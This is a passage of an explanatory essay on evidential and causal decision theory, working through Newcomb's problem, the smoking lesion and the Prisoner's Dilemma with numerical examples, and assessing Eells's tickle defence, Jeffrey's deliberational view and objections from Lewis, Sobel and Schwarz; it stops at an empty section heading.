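# The Tickle Defence and Ratifiability: When Evidential Agents Choose Like Causal Ones

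## Evidential and causal choice, and where they part

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose under uncertainty. On the standard account, a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. To calculate this, the utility of each possible outcome (a number for how much the agent wants it) is multiplied by the outcome's probability, and the products are added up. Since the 1970s philosophers have disagreed about which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses probabilities conditional on the act, so an act counts as good when learning that one will perform it would be good news. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act would bring about.

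An act that would be good news usually has good effects too. In a small family of puzzles, however, the act that would be the best news is not the one with the best effects, and in some of these puzzles evidential decision theory (EDT) seems to give advice that hardly anyone accepts. From 1981 on, several evidentialists answered with the tickle defence, the argument that an agent who knows its own desires already has any evidence its act could provide. They also proposed ratifiability, the requirement that an act still look best to an agent who supposes it has made a final decision to perform it. Both ideas are attempts to make evidential reasoning lead to the choices that causal reasoning would.

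### The two formulas

Studying for an exam changes a student's chance of passing, so she would be mistaken to decide against it just because an evening without studying is more pleasant whether she passes or fails. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives numbers for this case. Passing is worth 1 to the student if she studies and 5 if she doesn't, while failing is worth −8 if she studies and −2 if she doesn't. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

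That calculation uses the evidential formula. For an act A and two ways the world may be, S₁ and S₂, it is:

V(A) = P(S₁ | A) × u(A, S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × u(A, S₂)

Here u(A, S₁) is the utility of doing A when S₁ holds, and P(S₁ | A) is the agent's probability for S₁ given that it does A. Richard Jeffrey gave the theory its classic form in 1965. As he explains in the chapter *Decision*, the theory ranks acts together with everything else an agent might like to be true. For example, a person can prefer a sunny tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing that they can't control the weather.

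The causal formula looks almost the same, but the probabilities no longer depend on the act:

U(A) = P(S₁) × u(A, S₁) + P(S₂) × u(A, S₂)

The causal formula makes sense only if S₁ and S₂ are states in a strict sense, meaning ways the world may be that the act does not cause. "She passes" is not such a state, and putting it into the formula would repeat the student's mistake. The causal theorist therefore redraws the table with three states: the student would pass either way (probability 0.2), pass only if she studied (0.7), or fail either way (0.1). Nothing she does tonight affects which of these is true. Studying then scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and not studying −0.6, exactly as before. David Lewis, whose 1981 version of CDT is one of the standard ones, called states of this kind dependency hypotheses, because each specifies how the things the agent cares about depend on what the agent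 does.

Lewis had heard the basic idea nine years earlier from Robert Stalnaker, who proposed in a 1972 letter, published as *Letter to David Lewis* (Stalnaker 1980), to replace the probability of a state given the act with the probability of the conditional "if I were to do this, that would happen". Gibbard and Harper (1981) built a full theory on this proposal in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. There are several other versions, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, they make equivalent recommendations when a case meets their background assumptions. The simple formula above will do for the cases that follow.

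The two rules agree whenever acts leave the probabilities of states unchanged, because P(S | A) then equals P(S) and the two sums are identical. This is true of the student if her decision to study gives no evidence about which of the three kinds of student she is.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which the condition fails, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A player faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A being with a superb record of predicting people's choices has already predicted this one. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected the player to take both. The player knows all of this, and knows that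 the being will not touch the boxes again.

| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the player thinks the predictor is right 9 times in 10, whichever way people choose, and values money in proportion to the amount. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, does the sums for this case:

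V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(two boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

An agent who follows EDT takes one box, and by a wide margin. An agent who follows CDT reasons that the million is already either in the box or not, and assigns some probability p to its being there. One box is then worth $1,000,000 × p, and two boxes are worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Taking two boxes is better for every value of p, because it pays $1,000 more in each column of the table.

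It helps to write the evidential comparison as a single line:

V(one box) − V(two boxes) = 1,000,000 × [P(million | one box) − P(million | two boxes)] − 1,000

The bracket measures how much the choice changes the player's confidence that the million is there. With a predictor who is right 9 times in 10, it is 0.8, so taking one box leads by 799,000. The evidential agent takes both boxes, as the causal agent does, only if the bracket is below 0.001. A predictor who is right just 50.05% of the time makes the evidential agent indifferent, and any better record makes it choose one box.

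The intuitive case for taking one box is that people who do so nearly always leave with a million, people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand, and the only aim in the problem is money. Two-boxers reply, in Schwarz's version, that business-class passengers are on average richer than economy passengers, but nobody concludes that flying business class makes people rich. Likewise, the one-boxers had a better pair of options, a million or a million and a thousand, and took the smaller amount.

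Another argument for taking both boxes, which goes back to Nozick, involves a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the player to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full. The player can work out this advice without hearing it, and it seems odd to act against what a well-informed friend is certain to recommend. The philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out an even odder consequence in 1982. An evidential agent expects that once it sees the contents it will take both boxes, and that expectation is bad news about what it will see. So it would pay $100,000 to keep the opaque box shut until it has chosen. This has not changed the minds of convinced one-boxers, though it shows how much weight they give to the news.

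Opinion has stayed split. Nozick tried the puzzle on friends and students and reported that "these people seem to divide almost evenly on the problem", each half thinking the other half silly; a review of the essay collection *Newcomb's Problem* reprints the passage. Half a century later, the split among philosophers at large was still fairly close. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 31% of 1,071 philosophers accepted or leaned towards one box and 39% towards two. Among the 48 decision theorists in that group, 21% favoured one box and 73% two, so specialists mostly side with CDT. That is some evidence about the arguments, but the sample is small, and specialists may have chosen their field partly because of views like this one.

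The Prisoner's Dilemma produces the same clash without science fiction. Two partners in crime decide separately whether to confess. In Schwarz's version, each serves 5 years if both confess and 1 year if both keep silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves 8 years. Confessing is better for each prisoner whatever the partner does. Suppose, though, that the two are so similar that each is 80% confident the other will make the same choice. An evidential agent then keeps silent, because its expected sentence is 2.4 years if it keeps silent and 4 years if it confesses. A causal agent confesses. As with the boxes, reasonable people disagree about which choice is right.

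### The smoking lesion

Another case, on which most reasonable people agree, put evidentialists on the defensive. In the 1950s, when it became widely known that smokers get lung cancer far more often than non-smokers, tobacco companies promoted the idea that a gene might both incline people to smoke and give them cancer. In 1959, the statistician R. A. Fisher also urged scientists to take this idea seriously. It was wrong, since smoking does cause cancer, but one can ask what a person who believed it should do.

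Suppose cigarettes are harmless, but some people carry a gene that makes them want to smoke and, independently of smoking, gives them cancer. Ruth knows all this, but not whether she carries the gene. She would somewhat enjoy a cigarette, and she is very afraid of cancer. Should she smoke?

With Schwarz's numbers, a cigarette adds 1 to Ruth's utility and cancer subtracts 10. She thinks she has an 80% chance of cancer if she turns out to smoke and a 20% chance if she doesn't. The evidential formula gives 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 for smoking and 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2 for abstaining, so it looks as if an evidential Ruth must abstain. A causal Ruth smokes, because the cigarette makes her better off by 1 whether or not she is going to get cancer.

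In a 2021 blog post, *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Schwarz writes that almost everyone agrees that abstaining is the wrong advice here. Abstaining won't change Ruth's genes. She would lose a small pleasure and gain only a more cheerful estimate of her health, which wouldn't make her any healthier. Stalnaker, discussing a similar smoker in his letter, wrote that "only an ostrich" would count this sort of evidence as a reason to act. The evidential formula also gives the same result whether cigarettes cause cancer or are merely correlated with it, as long as the conditional probabilities are the same. The tobacco companies were counting on people to see a difference, since they expected customers who believed in the gene to go on smoking.

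Ruth's problem is awkward for a one-boxer because it has the same structure as Newcomb's. In each, one act is slightly better in every state but is a sign of a much worse state, which it does not cause. Anyone who takes one box because one-boxers end up rich could be told that Ruth should abstain because abstainers end up healthy. An evidentialist who wants to take one box and also let Ruth smoke has to find a relevant difference between the two cases, and one who would rather agree with CDT in both has to explain why the act stops being evidence of the worse state.

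### Common causes and screening off

Such an explanation starts from the fact that two events can be correlated although neither affects the other. Ana and Ben work in the same office and commute on the same railway line. One day in five the line breaks down, and on those days each of them is late with probability 0.9. On normal days each is late with probability 0.1, for reasons unrelated to the other. Someone at the office who sees that Ana is late should raise the probability that Ben is late to about 65%. If Ana is on time, it should drop to about 12%. Yet Ana has no influence on Ben. The breakdown is a common cause, an event that produces two others and so makes them correlated.

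Now suppose the person at the office hears on the radio that the line has broken down. The probability that Ben is late rises to 90%, and it stays there whether or not Ana then walks in late. The breakdown screens off Ana's lateness from Ben's. In general, a fact C screens off A from S when, for someone who knows C, learning A does not change the probability of S, or in symbols, P(S | A and C) = P(S | C). It would be silly for Ana to take a taxi in the hope of making Ben punctual.

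In Ruth's story the gene is the common cause, the cigarette is like Ana's lateness and the cancer is like Ben's. Jeffrey works through a version of this in *Decision*. His smoker thinks there is a 30% chance of carrying the bad form of the gene. Carriers smoke with probability 0.9 and get cancer with probability 0.2; for everyone else the figures are 0.5 and 0.01. For a smoker who believes this and knows nothing more, the chance of cancer is 9.3% conditional on continuing to smoke and 2.5% conditional on quitting. With Jeffrey's utilities, quitting is better by 1.8. This evidential case for quitting lasts only until the smoker learns which form of the gene they carry, because continuing is then better either way. With the bad form, the chance of cancer is 20% with or without cigarettes, and continuing is better by 4.2. With the good form, the chance is 1% with or without cigarettes, and continuing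 is better by 4.96.

Jeffrey adds that the smoker does not know whether she has the gene. A genetic test would reconcile EDT with CDT here, but Ruth has no test, and the player in Newcomb's problem cannot look up what the predictor saw. Both can, however, examine their own minds to some extent. Ruth can notice whether she wants a cigarette, and by hypothesis the gene leads people to smoke by making them want to. The predictor presumably relied on something in the player's mind, which the player may also be able to examine.

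An agent's knowledge of itself might have the same effect as the test. If so, by the time the agent chooses, its act would not change the probabilities of the states, and the evidential sum would equal the causal sum for every available act. EDT would then permit Ruth to smoke, and an evidential player would take both boxes. Since either rule would lead to these choices, an observer could not tell from them which rule the agent follows. It seems the observer could tell only from a problem in which the act still provides some evidence about the state, given everything the agent knows about itself.

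## How knowing one's own desires could remove the evidence, 1981–1982

The easiest cases for the tickle defence are those in which the hidden cause produces a feeling. Brian Skyrms described one in 1980, and Ellery Eells retells it in *A general defense of PMCEU*, a chapter of his 1982 book. PMCEU is the principle of maximizing conditional expected utility, Eells's name for the evidential rule. In Skyrms's example, a lesion makes people eat a lot of cholesterol and, separately, hardens their arteries, while the cholesterol itself does no harm. A man who knows this is deciding whether to eat eggs benedict. Suppose he also knows that the lesion increases people's appetite for cholesterol by giving them a tickle in the taste buds. He can then tell whether he has the lesion by whether he feels the tickle. Once he knows, his probability of hardened arteries is the same whether or not he eats the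 eggs, so an evidential agent who likes eggs benedict will eat them.

This works only because Skyrms included the tickle in his example. Ruth's gene might not cause any distinctive sensation, and a player in Newcomb's problem has no reason to expect a special feeling whenever the million is in the box. Eells argued that a rational agent always has something that can replace the tickle.

Eells says at the outset of *Rational Decision and Causality* that he thinks taking both boxes is right. Several philosophers who agreed with him about the boxes had given up the evidential rule, and some had built causal theories to replace it. Eells wanted to keep the rule and show that it also leads to taking both boxes.

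Evidentialists had reasons for wanting this. Khan (2023) points out in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* that the evidential formula, unlike the causal one, gives the same answer however one divides the possibilities into states. The evidential formula also contains no causal terms. According to Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, causal notions were what Jeffrey most wanted to keep out of the foundations of decision theory.

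### Eells's premises

Eells assumes that problems of this kind involve a common cause. In Ruth's case it is the gene, and in Newcomb's problem it is whatever feature of the player allowed the predictor to forecast the choice. In a passage that Huttegger quotes, Eells also assumes that the cause makes a rational person perform the telltale act by giving that person beliefs and desires in light of which the act really is the best one. Ruth's gene makes her want a cigarette, which gives her a reason to smoke. The assumption excludes a gene that moves her hand to the packet while she is still thinking, or that makes her smoke against her own judgement.

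Ruth must also believe that the gene works this way, because expected utilities are calculated with the agent's own probabilities. If she thought the gene acted directly on the muscles of her hand, smoking would still be a bad sign from her point of view, even if she was wrong. Causal information enters Eells's argument through these beliefs. The evidential rule contains no causal terms, but it uses Ruth's conditional probabilities, which are affected by what she believes about the gene.

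The agent must also know what she believes and wants. Let T, which Eells calls a metatickle, be the proposition that describes her beliefs and desires. Unlike an ordinary tickle, which is a sensation that the cause may or may not produce, a metatickle is a fact about the agent's own probabilities and utilities. Anyone to whom decision theory applies has these, so there is always a true proposition of this kind, though the agent may not know it. David Lewis objected in 1981 that a theory of choice should also work for people who know themselves less well.

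Finally, the cause must not alter the agent's decision rule, the way the agent gets from beliefs and desires to a choice. Suppose the gene made its carriers worse at weighing distant harms. Two people with the same beliefs and desires might then choose differently, and the choice would again be a sign of the gene. Eells, quoted by Khan, sets this possibility aside because the agent believes that whatever made him rational, "his training, genetic make-up, and so on", has an overwhelming influence, so that the common cause makes no difference to which act he concludes is correct. That is plausible for a gene that causes a craving, but less so for whatever the predictor detected.

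Eells admits that these assumptions are idealizations. In *A general defense of PMCEU* he replaces them with weaker ones that allow any number of acts and states, and offers two theorems to show that the evidential rule is right wherever the causal rule is.

### From the premises to the causal choice

Write C for the common cause, A for the act and S for the state, so that for Ruth these are the gene, smoking and getting cancer. Khan sets out the derivation in a few lines. The cause influences the act only through the beliefs and desires that T describes, and it leaves the decision rule alone. So for an agent who knows T, the cause makes no further difference to the probability of the act:

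P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not-C)

Probabilistic independence is symmetrical. If learning C would not change the probability of A, then learning A would not change the probability of C:

P(C | T and A) = P(C | T)

In words, once Ruth knows what she wants, smoking is no longer evidence that she has the gene. To get from the gene to cancer, split the probability of cancer according to whether she has the gene:

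P(S | T and A) = P(S | T, A and C) × P(C | T and A) + P(S | T, A and not-C) × P(not-C | T and A)

By the previous step, A can be dropped from the two probabilities of the cause. It can also be dropped from the two probabilities of cancer, because the cigarette makes no difference to the cancer risk of someone who has the gene, or of someone who doesn't. What remains on the right is P(S | T), so:

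P(S | T and A) = P(S | T)

The metatickle T screens off every act from the state, so an agent who knows T can replace P(S | A) with P(S) in the evidential formula. This gives the causal formula, so V(A) equals U(A) for both smoking and abstaining.

Dropping A from the probabilities of cancer requires a separate assumption about the causal structure. The story of the commuters Ana and Ben satisfied it, and philosophers call this structure a conjunctive fork. Eells and Sober, in *Common Causes and Decision Theory* (1986), acknowledge that the 1982 defence relied on this assumption and offer a defence that does not.

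The two formulas now use the same probabilities, but these may differ from the ones the agent had before learning T. A craving, for instance, makes the gene more likely. The change doesn't matter in Ruth's problem, because smoking is better by the same amount however likely cancer is. Sobel points out that some Newcomb-like problems have no act that is better in every state. In those problems, both rules can select an act that a causal agent with the original probabilities would have rejected.

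### A smoker in numbers

Leo believes that he has a 50% chance of carrying a lesion that always leads to cancer. Cancer would cost him 100 units of utility. Smoking is worth 1 to him and does not cause cancer. He also believes that 90% of people with the lesion feel a craving for cigarettes, as do 10% of people without it. Of those who feel the craving, 90% smoke, and of those who don't, 10% smoke, whether or not they have the lesion. Among 1,000 such people, the numbers are:

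| | Lesion, smokes | Lesion, abstains | No lesion, smokes | No lesion, abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craving | 405 | 45 | 45 | 5 |
| No craving | 5 | 45 | 45 | 405 |

Suppose first that Leo has not noticed whether he has a craving. There are 500 smokers in the table, and 410 of them have the lesion, which is 82%. Of the 500 abstainers, 90 have it, which is 18%. His evidential values are:

V(smoke) = 0.82 × (−99) + 0.18 × 1 = −81

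V(abstain) = 0.18 × (−100) + 0.82 × 0 = −18

So he abstains, and gives up a harmless pleasure because of what it would indicate. Then he notices that he badly wants a cigarette, so only the top row applies to him. In that row, 405 of the 450 smokers and 45 of the 50 abstainers have the lesion, which is 90% of each group. Smoking now has a value of 0.9 × (−99) + 0.1 × 1 = −89, and abstaining has a value of −90. If he had found no craving, both proportions would have been 10%, and smoking would still have been better, at −9 compared with −10.

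| What Leo knows | Chance of lesion if he smokes | Chance of lesion if he abstains | V(smoke) | V(abstain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about cravings | 82% | 18% | −81 | −18 |
| He has a craving | 90% | 90% | −89 | −90 |
| He has no craving | 10% | 10% | −9 | −10 |

A causal agent in Leo's position would prefer smoking by 1 in every row. Before introspection, it would value smoking at −49 and not smoking at −50, because it would use the unconditional probability of 50% for both acts. Once Leo knows whether he has a craving, his evidential values equal the causal ones.

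Unlike the tickle in the eggs benedict story, Leo's craving leaves him unsure whether he has the lesion, since one person in ten with a craving doesn't have it. The defence can work even if the craving is quite a poor guide to the lesion, as long as the act adds nothing to what he already knows. The craving is still bad news, because it raises the chance of cancer from 50% to 90%, but he has this news before he decides, and abstaining would not change it.

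The example simplifies Eells's account. Leo values smoking at 1 with or without the craving, so he smokes either way, whereas in Eells's account the common cause leads to the act by making it worth doing. The example would fit that account if smoking were worth −1 to someone without the craving. That person would abstain, because abstaining would have a value of −10 and smoking a value of −11, while someone with the craving would smoke. If everyone chose this way, smoking would be a perfect sign of the craving, and a researcher who saw only who smoked would learn a good deal about who had the lesion. Leo would still learn nothing from his own choice, because he would already know about the craving.

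The table also shows why Eells has to assume self-knowledge and cannot derive it from the evidential rule. Suppose Leo could decide whether to examine his feelings, and thinks the figures in the first row apply to him as long as he doesn't. If he looks, he will smoke regardless of what he finds, and his expected value is −49, halfway between −89 and −9. If he doesn't look, he will abstain, at −18. So an evidential Leo would rather not find out what he wants, and would give up as much as 31 units of expected value to avoid it. Skyrms found the same oddity in the evidential player who pays to keep the opaque box shut.

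### Slips between choosing and doing

Leo gains only 1 unit from smoking, against a possible loss of 100. If smoking raised the probability of the lesion by more than one percentage point, given everything he knew about himself, an evidential Leo would abstain, so even a small remaining correlation would defeat the argument.

The defence may fail if people do not always do what they have chosen to do. Suppose the lesion also weakens resolve, so that some carriers who decide against smoking light a cigarette anyway. Even if Leo knew all his beliefs and desires, smoking would still be some evidence of the lesion, because the slip does not come from those beliefs and desires. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (Armendt 1988) therefore lists a further premise in the later versions of Eells's defence, that any tendency to slip is symmetric, so that the direction of a slip is not evidence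 about the state.

Eells and Sober defended a premise of this kind by asking what the agent would have to believe if it were false. They argued that a person who thinks his act will match the state whatever he decides has no use for a theory of rational decision, so his case is hardly an objection to the evidential rule. Armendt replied that a person can be more likely to slip in one direction without being certain to slip. Someone who fails to carry out his decision one time in ten still has a real decision to make, and an evidential agent may make it badly.

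Arif Ahmed, a present-day evidentialist, has a different answer, which Schwarz reports in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*. If the gene can interfere between the intention to smoke and the smoking, the agent controls only whether to try. Trying is not evidence of the gene even if succeeding is, so an evidential agent will try. Schwarz thinks this is right, and it does seem to solve the smoker's case. But it requires describing the options in terms of what the agent fully controls, which is a drawback for a theory whose appeal was that the description of the problem did not much matter.

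### Jeffrey's version

Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision Defended* (1981) reached a similar conclusion without assuming a common cause. Jeffrey argues that people revise their beliefs while deliberating and act on the ones they end up with. In a passage that both Huttegger and Khan quote, he says that "my credences and desirabilities at the end of deliberation" underlie his choice. Credences are degrees of belief, and desirability is Jeffrey's term for how much the agent would welcome the truth of a proposition. The desirability of an act is its evidential expected utility.

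In Newcomb's problem, a player who has not yet started deliberating would learn a lot about the opaque box from finding out which choice he will make. As he deliberates, he can tell which way he is leaning and adjust his confidence that the million is there. Jeffrey thinks that by the time the player has decided, he has already taken account of everything his choice could indicate. He then learns nothing new about the opaque box from acting, so he is better off taking the extra thousand. Khan summarizes the idea as a rule that the agent should maximize news value as she now expects to estimate it after deciding, not as she estimates it beforehand.

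This argument has a gap. Suppose the player is 99% sure that he will take both boxes, and still thinks the predictor is right 9 times in 10 whichever choice people make. His probability for the million has fallen to 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.108, close to the 0.1 he would reach if he were certain. But his probability for the million *given that he takes one box* is still 0.9, so the evidential formula still puts one box ahead by $799,000. Growing surer of his act has lowered his probability for the million without changing the two conditional probabilities. Certainty doesn't help either, because he then gives taking one box a probability of zero, and the standard definition gives no value to a probability conditional on such an event. Schwarz raises the same difficulty for Ahmed's later argument that a smoker learns about his desires by becoming confident that he will smoke.

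Eells's version has an answer here, because his agent learns more than which act he will choose. Leo's conditional probabilities were 82% and 18% before he noticed the craving, and both were 90% afterwards. They became equal because he learned why he was inclined to smoke, and that reason connected the inclination with the lesion. Jeffrey's conclusion follows only if the player's two conditional probabilities also converge during deliberation. Huttegger calls both men "somewhat cavalier" about this, since neither explained how the final credences arise from the initial ones. Skyrms, and later Huttegger, built mathematical models of deliberation to find out whether the two probabilities would meet in time.

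### Both boxes, and who wants them

Eells also applied his argument to Newcomb's problem. A player who knows T thinks the million equally likely to be there whichever choice he makes, so he values the two options as a causal agent would and takes both boxes. Even if he notices a strong inclination to take one box, and so thinks it 90% likely that the million is there, he compares expected values of $900,000 and $901,000 and takes both. If he always reasons this way, a good predictor will have foreseen it, so he should expect the opaque box to be empty and to leave with $1,000.

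The premise that the cause does not affect the decision rule looks weakest in Newcomb's problem. A predictor could succeed by finding out which rule each player follows, since causal agents take both boxes and unreflective evidential agents take one. Two players with the same beliefs and the same desire for money might then choose differently because they follow different rules, which the predictor had detected. To screen off the prediction, a player would need to know his own rule as well as his beliefs and desires. Armendt's restatement of the defence allows for this by making the agent aware of his deliberation too, but it therefore requires more self-knowledge.

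Eells welcomed this result, concluding in *Newcomb's paradox*, the chapter of his book on the original problem, that "one can consistently be both a CEU-maximizer and a 'two-boxer'", where CEU is conditional expected utility. The choice between one box and two would then no longer divide evidentialists from their critics. He adds that he is not trying to persuade anyone that taking two boxes is right.

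For many evidentialists, however, one-boxing is a large part of the theory's appeal. They think that people who leave with a million have chosen well, and an evidential theory that leads to the same choices as CDT no longer explains why. Huttegger describes evidentialists as being at a crossroads, where they can either defend one-boxing or try to bring causal considerations into their theory. Sobel calls the first option "stonewalling".

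Small changes to the story can affect whether taking both boxes seems right. The essay *Can you control the past?* replaces the predictor with the chooser's long-dead great-grandfather, who was right only 80% of the time and left both boxes in the attic. An evidential agent who hasn't examined itself still takes one box, because the expected payoff is $800,000, against $201,000 for taking both. The essay describes leaving the thousand dollars behind as much harder to accept in this version. Someone with that reaction will be glad if self-knowledge makes evidentialists take both boxes, while a committed one-boxer will see it as a way of talking oneself out of a fortune.

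Some evidentialists want to use the defence only in some cases. According to Schwarz, Ahmed accepts it for the smoking lesion but holds that EDT recommends cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma between similar people, and that this advice is not obviously wrong. The two cases may well differ in a way that supports him. A smoker can usually feel a craving before deciding, whereas two similar prisoners may reason alike right up to the moment of choice, with no earlier sign for either to notice. An evidentialist who wants to let Ruth smoke and still have her take one box must claim that she can know the gene's influence before she acts, but cannot fully know whatever the predictor relied on until she chooses.

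## How much self-knowledge the defence needs

David Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for the kind of agent Eells described. In a passage of his 1981 paper that Huttegger quotes, he grants that a fully rational agent never faces a Newcomb problem, at least if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thinks decision theory should also guide the "partly rational agent", whose acts may be influenced by something besides its beliefs and desires, or who may be unable to tell exactly how strong those beliefs and desires are before acting. In both cases the agent's act can still be evidence about the state.

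Suppose Ruth cannot tell a faint craving from no craving. EDT may then favour giving up her cigarette, while CDT favours smoking as long as she believes that smoking won't affect her genes. Eells conceded part of the point in 1985, when he wrote that "it is desirable for a decision theory to be applicable to less sophisticated agents" (quoted by Sobel).

### Comparing theories at their best

Huttegger replies that every theory of rational choice idealizes. CDT requires a probability for each dependency hypothesis, so its ideal agent has thought through every relevant causal relationship, which is also more than most people can manage. In his view, whether people can follow a theory is a separate question from whether it guides them well when they do. He would answer the second question by comparing the best version of CDT with the best version of EDT, whose agent knows its own mind. He also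 thinks this self-knowledge is less to ask than it seems, citing Stalnaker's 1996 remark that it is hard to see how anyone acts on beliefs they have no access to, and that if beliefs can be unconscious, so can beliefs about beliefs.

Schwarz disagrees about access, pointing out in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* that decision theory only requires an agent to choose an act that maximizes expected utility by its actual beliefs and desires. The agent doesn't have to know what these are or calculate the expected utility. One can imagine a creature that always chooses correctly by this standard but is completely ignorant of its own mind. Such a creature wouldn't be very exotic, since many psychological theories hold that people sometimes act on desires they don't know they have.

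Huttegger's reply seems right about how to compare two ideals, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that Armendt finds in Eells and Sober, that CDT is superfluous because EDT gives the correct answer wherever a theory of rational choice is relevant. That claim covers imperfect agents too. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential player who is slightly wrong about himself may not take both boxes, while a causal player takes both even if his probabilities are wildly inaccurate.

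Sobel's Popcorn Problem is an objection that applies even to ideal agents. A man at the cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that the word POPCORN flashes on the screen, too briefly for him to notice, exactly when there is popcorn, and that he is so suggestible that he will almost certainly go to the lobby if it flashes and stay put if it doesn't. Going would therefore be an excellent sign that there is popcorn. But unlike taking both boxes, going is not better in every state, because a wasted trip is very bad.

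Suppose finding popcorn is worth 10 and a wasted trip −10, while staying is worth −1 if there was popcorn and 0 if there wasn't. The man thinks the chance of popcorn is 5%, but 95% conditional on his going. The causal value of going is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (−10) = −9, so he should stay. The evidential value is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−10) = 9, so an evidential agent leans towards going. The leaning makes him more confident that he will go, and therefore that there is popcorn. Sobel is willing to grant that the act eventually gives no further evidence. By then, however, the man is confident of popcorn whether he goes or stays, so both rules, applied to his new beliefs, favour going, although the counter has probably been empty all along.

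An evidentialist could reply that the man knows he is going because of a calculation, and that nothing he has learned suggests the signal flashed. Huw Price makes a similar argument, discussed later in this section. If the reply fails, removing the correlation isn't enough, because the agent must also do so without talking himself into a false belief.

Sobel (1991), in *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles*, adds that ideal evidential and causal agents would hope for different things in some cases where the act is someone else's. If Ruth hears that her brother has given up smoking, that is good news about his genes, even if she knows her own cravings perfectly.

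### Influences the agent cannot see

Eells assumed that the common cause works through beliefs and desires the agent knows about, and that it does not affect the decision rule. Either assumption can fail while the other holds.

A cause might affect what an agent does without working through his desires. Leo, the smoker in the earlier example, knows that he has a craving and so a 90% chance of carrying the lesion. Suppose he is equally likely to decide either way, and that 6% of carriers who decide against a cigarette light one anyway, while everyone else acts as they decided. The chance of the lesion is then 90.5% if he smokes and 89.4% if he abstains. With 1 unit of pleasure against 100 units of harm, that gap of 1.1 percentage points is enough to make Leo abstain if he is an evidential agent. If only 5% of such carriers slip, the gap is 0.9 points and he smokes. Ordinary weakness of will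 can therefore defeat the defence, unless one follows Ahmed and describes Leo's option as trying to smoke.

Redescribing the option doesn't help if the cause changes the decision rule. Suppose the lesion makes carriers ignore distant harms when they deliberate. Trying to smoke is then as much a sign of the lesion as smoking is. In Armendt's version of the defence, the agent knows its own deliberation as well as its beliefs and desires, so Leo could in principle notice that he is ignoring the harm. But a person whose reasoning has this fault is badly placed to notice it.

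The cause may also be visible to a predictor but not to the agent. Schwarz describes a case of this that needs no superhuman predictor. You swallow a pill that stops you forming memories for a few minutes. An experimenter then shows you a transparent box containing $10 and an opaque box containing $1,000 or nothing, and whatever you take goes to your favourite charity. The experimenter explains that you made the same choice yesterday and have forgotten it because of the pill. The $1,000 is there only if you took the opaque box alone yesterday. You have watched the experimenter do this with many other people and predict their choices correctly. Schwarz thinks that many people in this position would give the experimenter's story a probability above 0.8.

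If some unnoticed habit of thought tips the subject the same way on both days, today's choice will still be evidence about yesterday's, and so about the box, however carefully she examines her beliefs and desires today. Huttegger accepts that it is not irrational to believe that a predictor knows more than you do about how you decide. But he finds this belief uncomfortable, because a person who holds it no longer sees her choice as coming purely from her own reasons or, in his phrase, as made with integrity.

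### The threshold

How strong must such a hidden influence be? In the cases with a sure extra gain, one can work it out exactly. Call the gain c. It is the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem and the pleasure of the cigarette in Leo's. If the agent forgoes it, the outcome is worth a in the good state and b in the bad one. If the agent takes it, the outcomes are worth a + c and b + c. Let T stand for everything the agent knows about itself. Then:

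V(forgo) = b + (a − b) × P(good | forgo and T)

V(take) = b + c + (a − b) × P(good | take and T)

Subtracting one from the other gives:

V(forgo) − V(take) = (a − b) × r − c

The residual correlation, r = P(good | forgo and T) − P(good | take and T), is the difference the act still makes to the probability of the good state after the agent has used all its self-knowledge. CDT always recommends taking the gain, while EDT recommends forgoing it exactly when r > c/(a − b).

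| Problem | Sure gain, c | Stake on the state, a − b | Threshold, c/(a − b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| Schwarz's pill | $10 | $1,000 | 0.01 |
| Leo | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Ruth | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

So the defence can succeed with imperfect self-knowledge, but how imperfect depends on the stakes. In Ruth's problem, the correlation is 0.6 before any introspection, and she may smoke even if a sixth of it remains. In Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who is right 9 times in 10, the correlation starts at 0.8, and the player may take both boxes only if no more than 1/800 of it remains.

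The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't quite fit the formula, because confessing saves a prisoner one year if the partner keeps silent and three if the partner confesses. With the prison terms Schwarz uses, an evidential prisoner keeps silent as long as she is more than two-thirds confident that her partner's choice will match hers, whichever she makes. That threshold corresponds to a residual correlation of one third. A prisoner who starts out 80% confident would need to learn only a moderate amount about herself before confessing.

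The formula also implies that with any positive residual correlation, however small, EDT and CDT will disagree if the prize is large enough compared with the sure gain. They agree at all stakes only if screening off is exact. Eells's premises, taken literally, imply exact screening off, but if they are only nearly true, EDT and CDT agree only up to a certain size of prize.

### Reading a craving imperfectly

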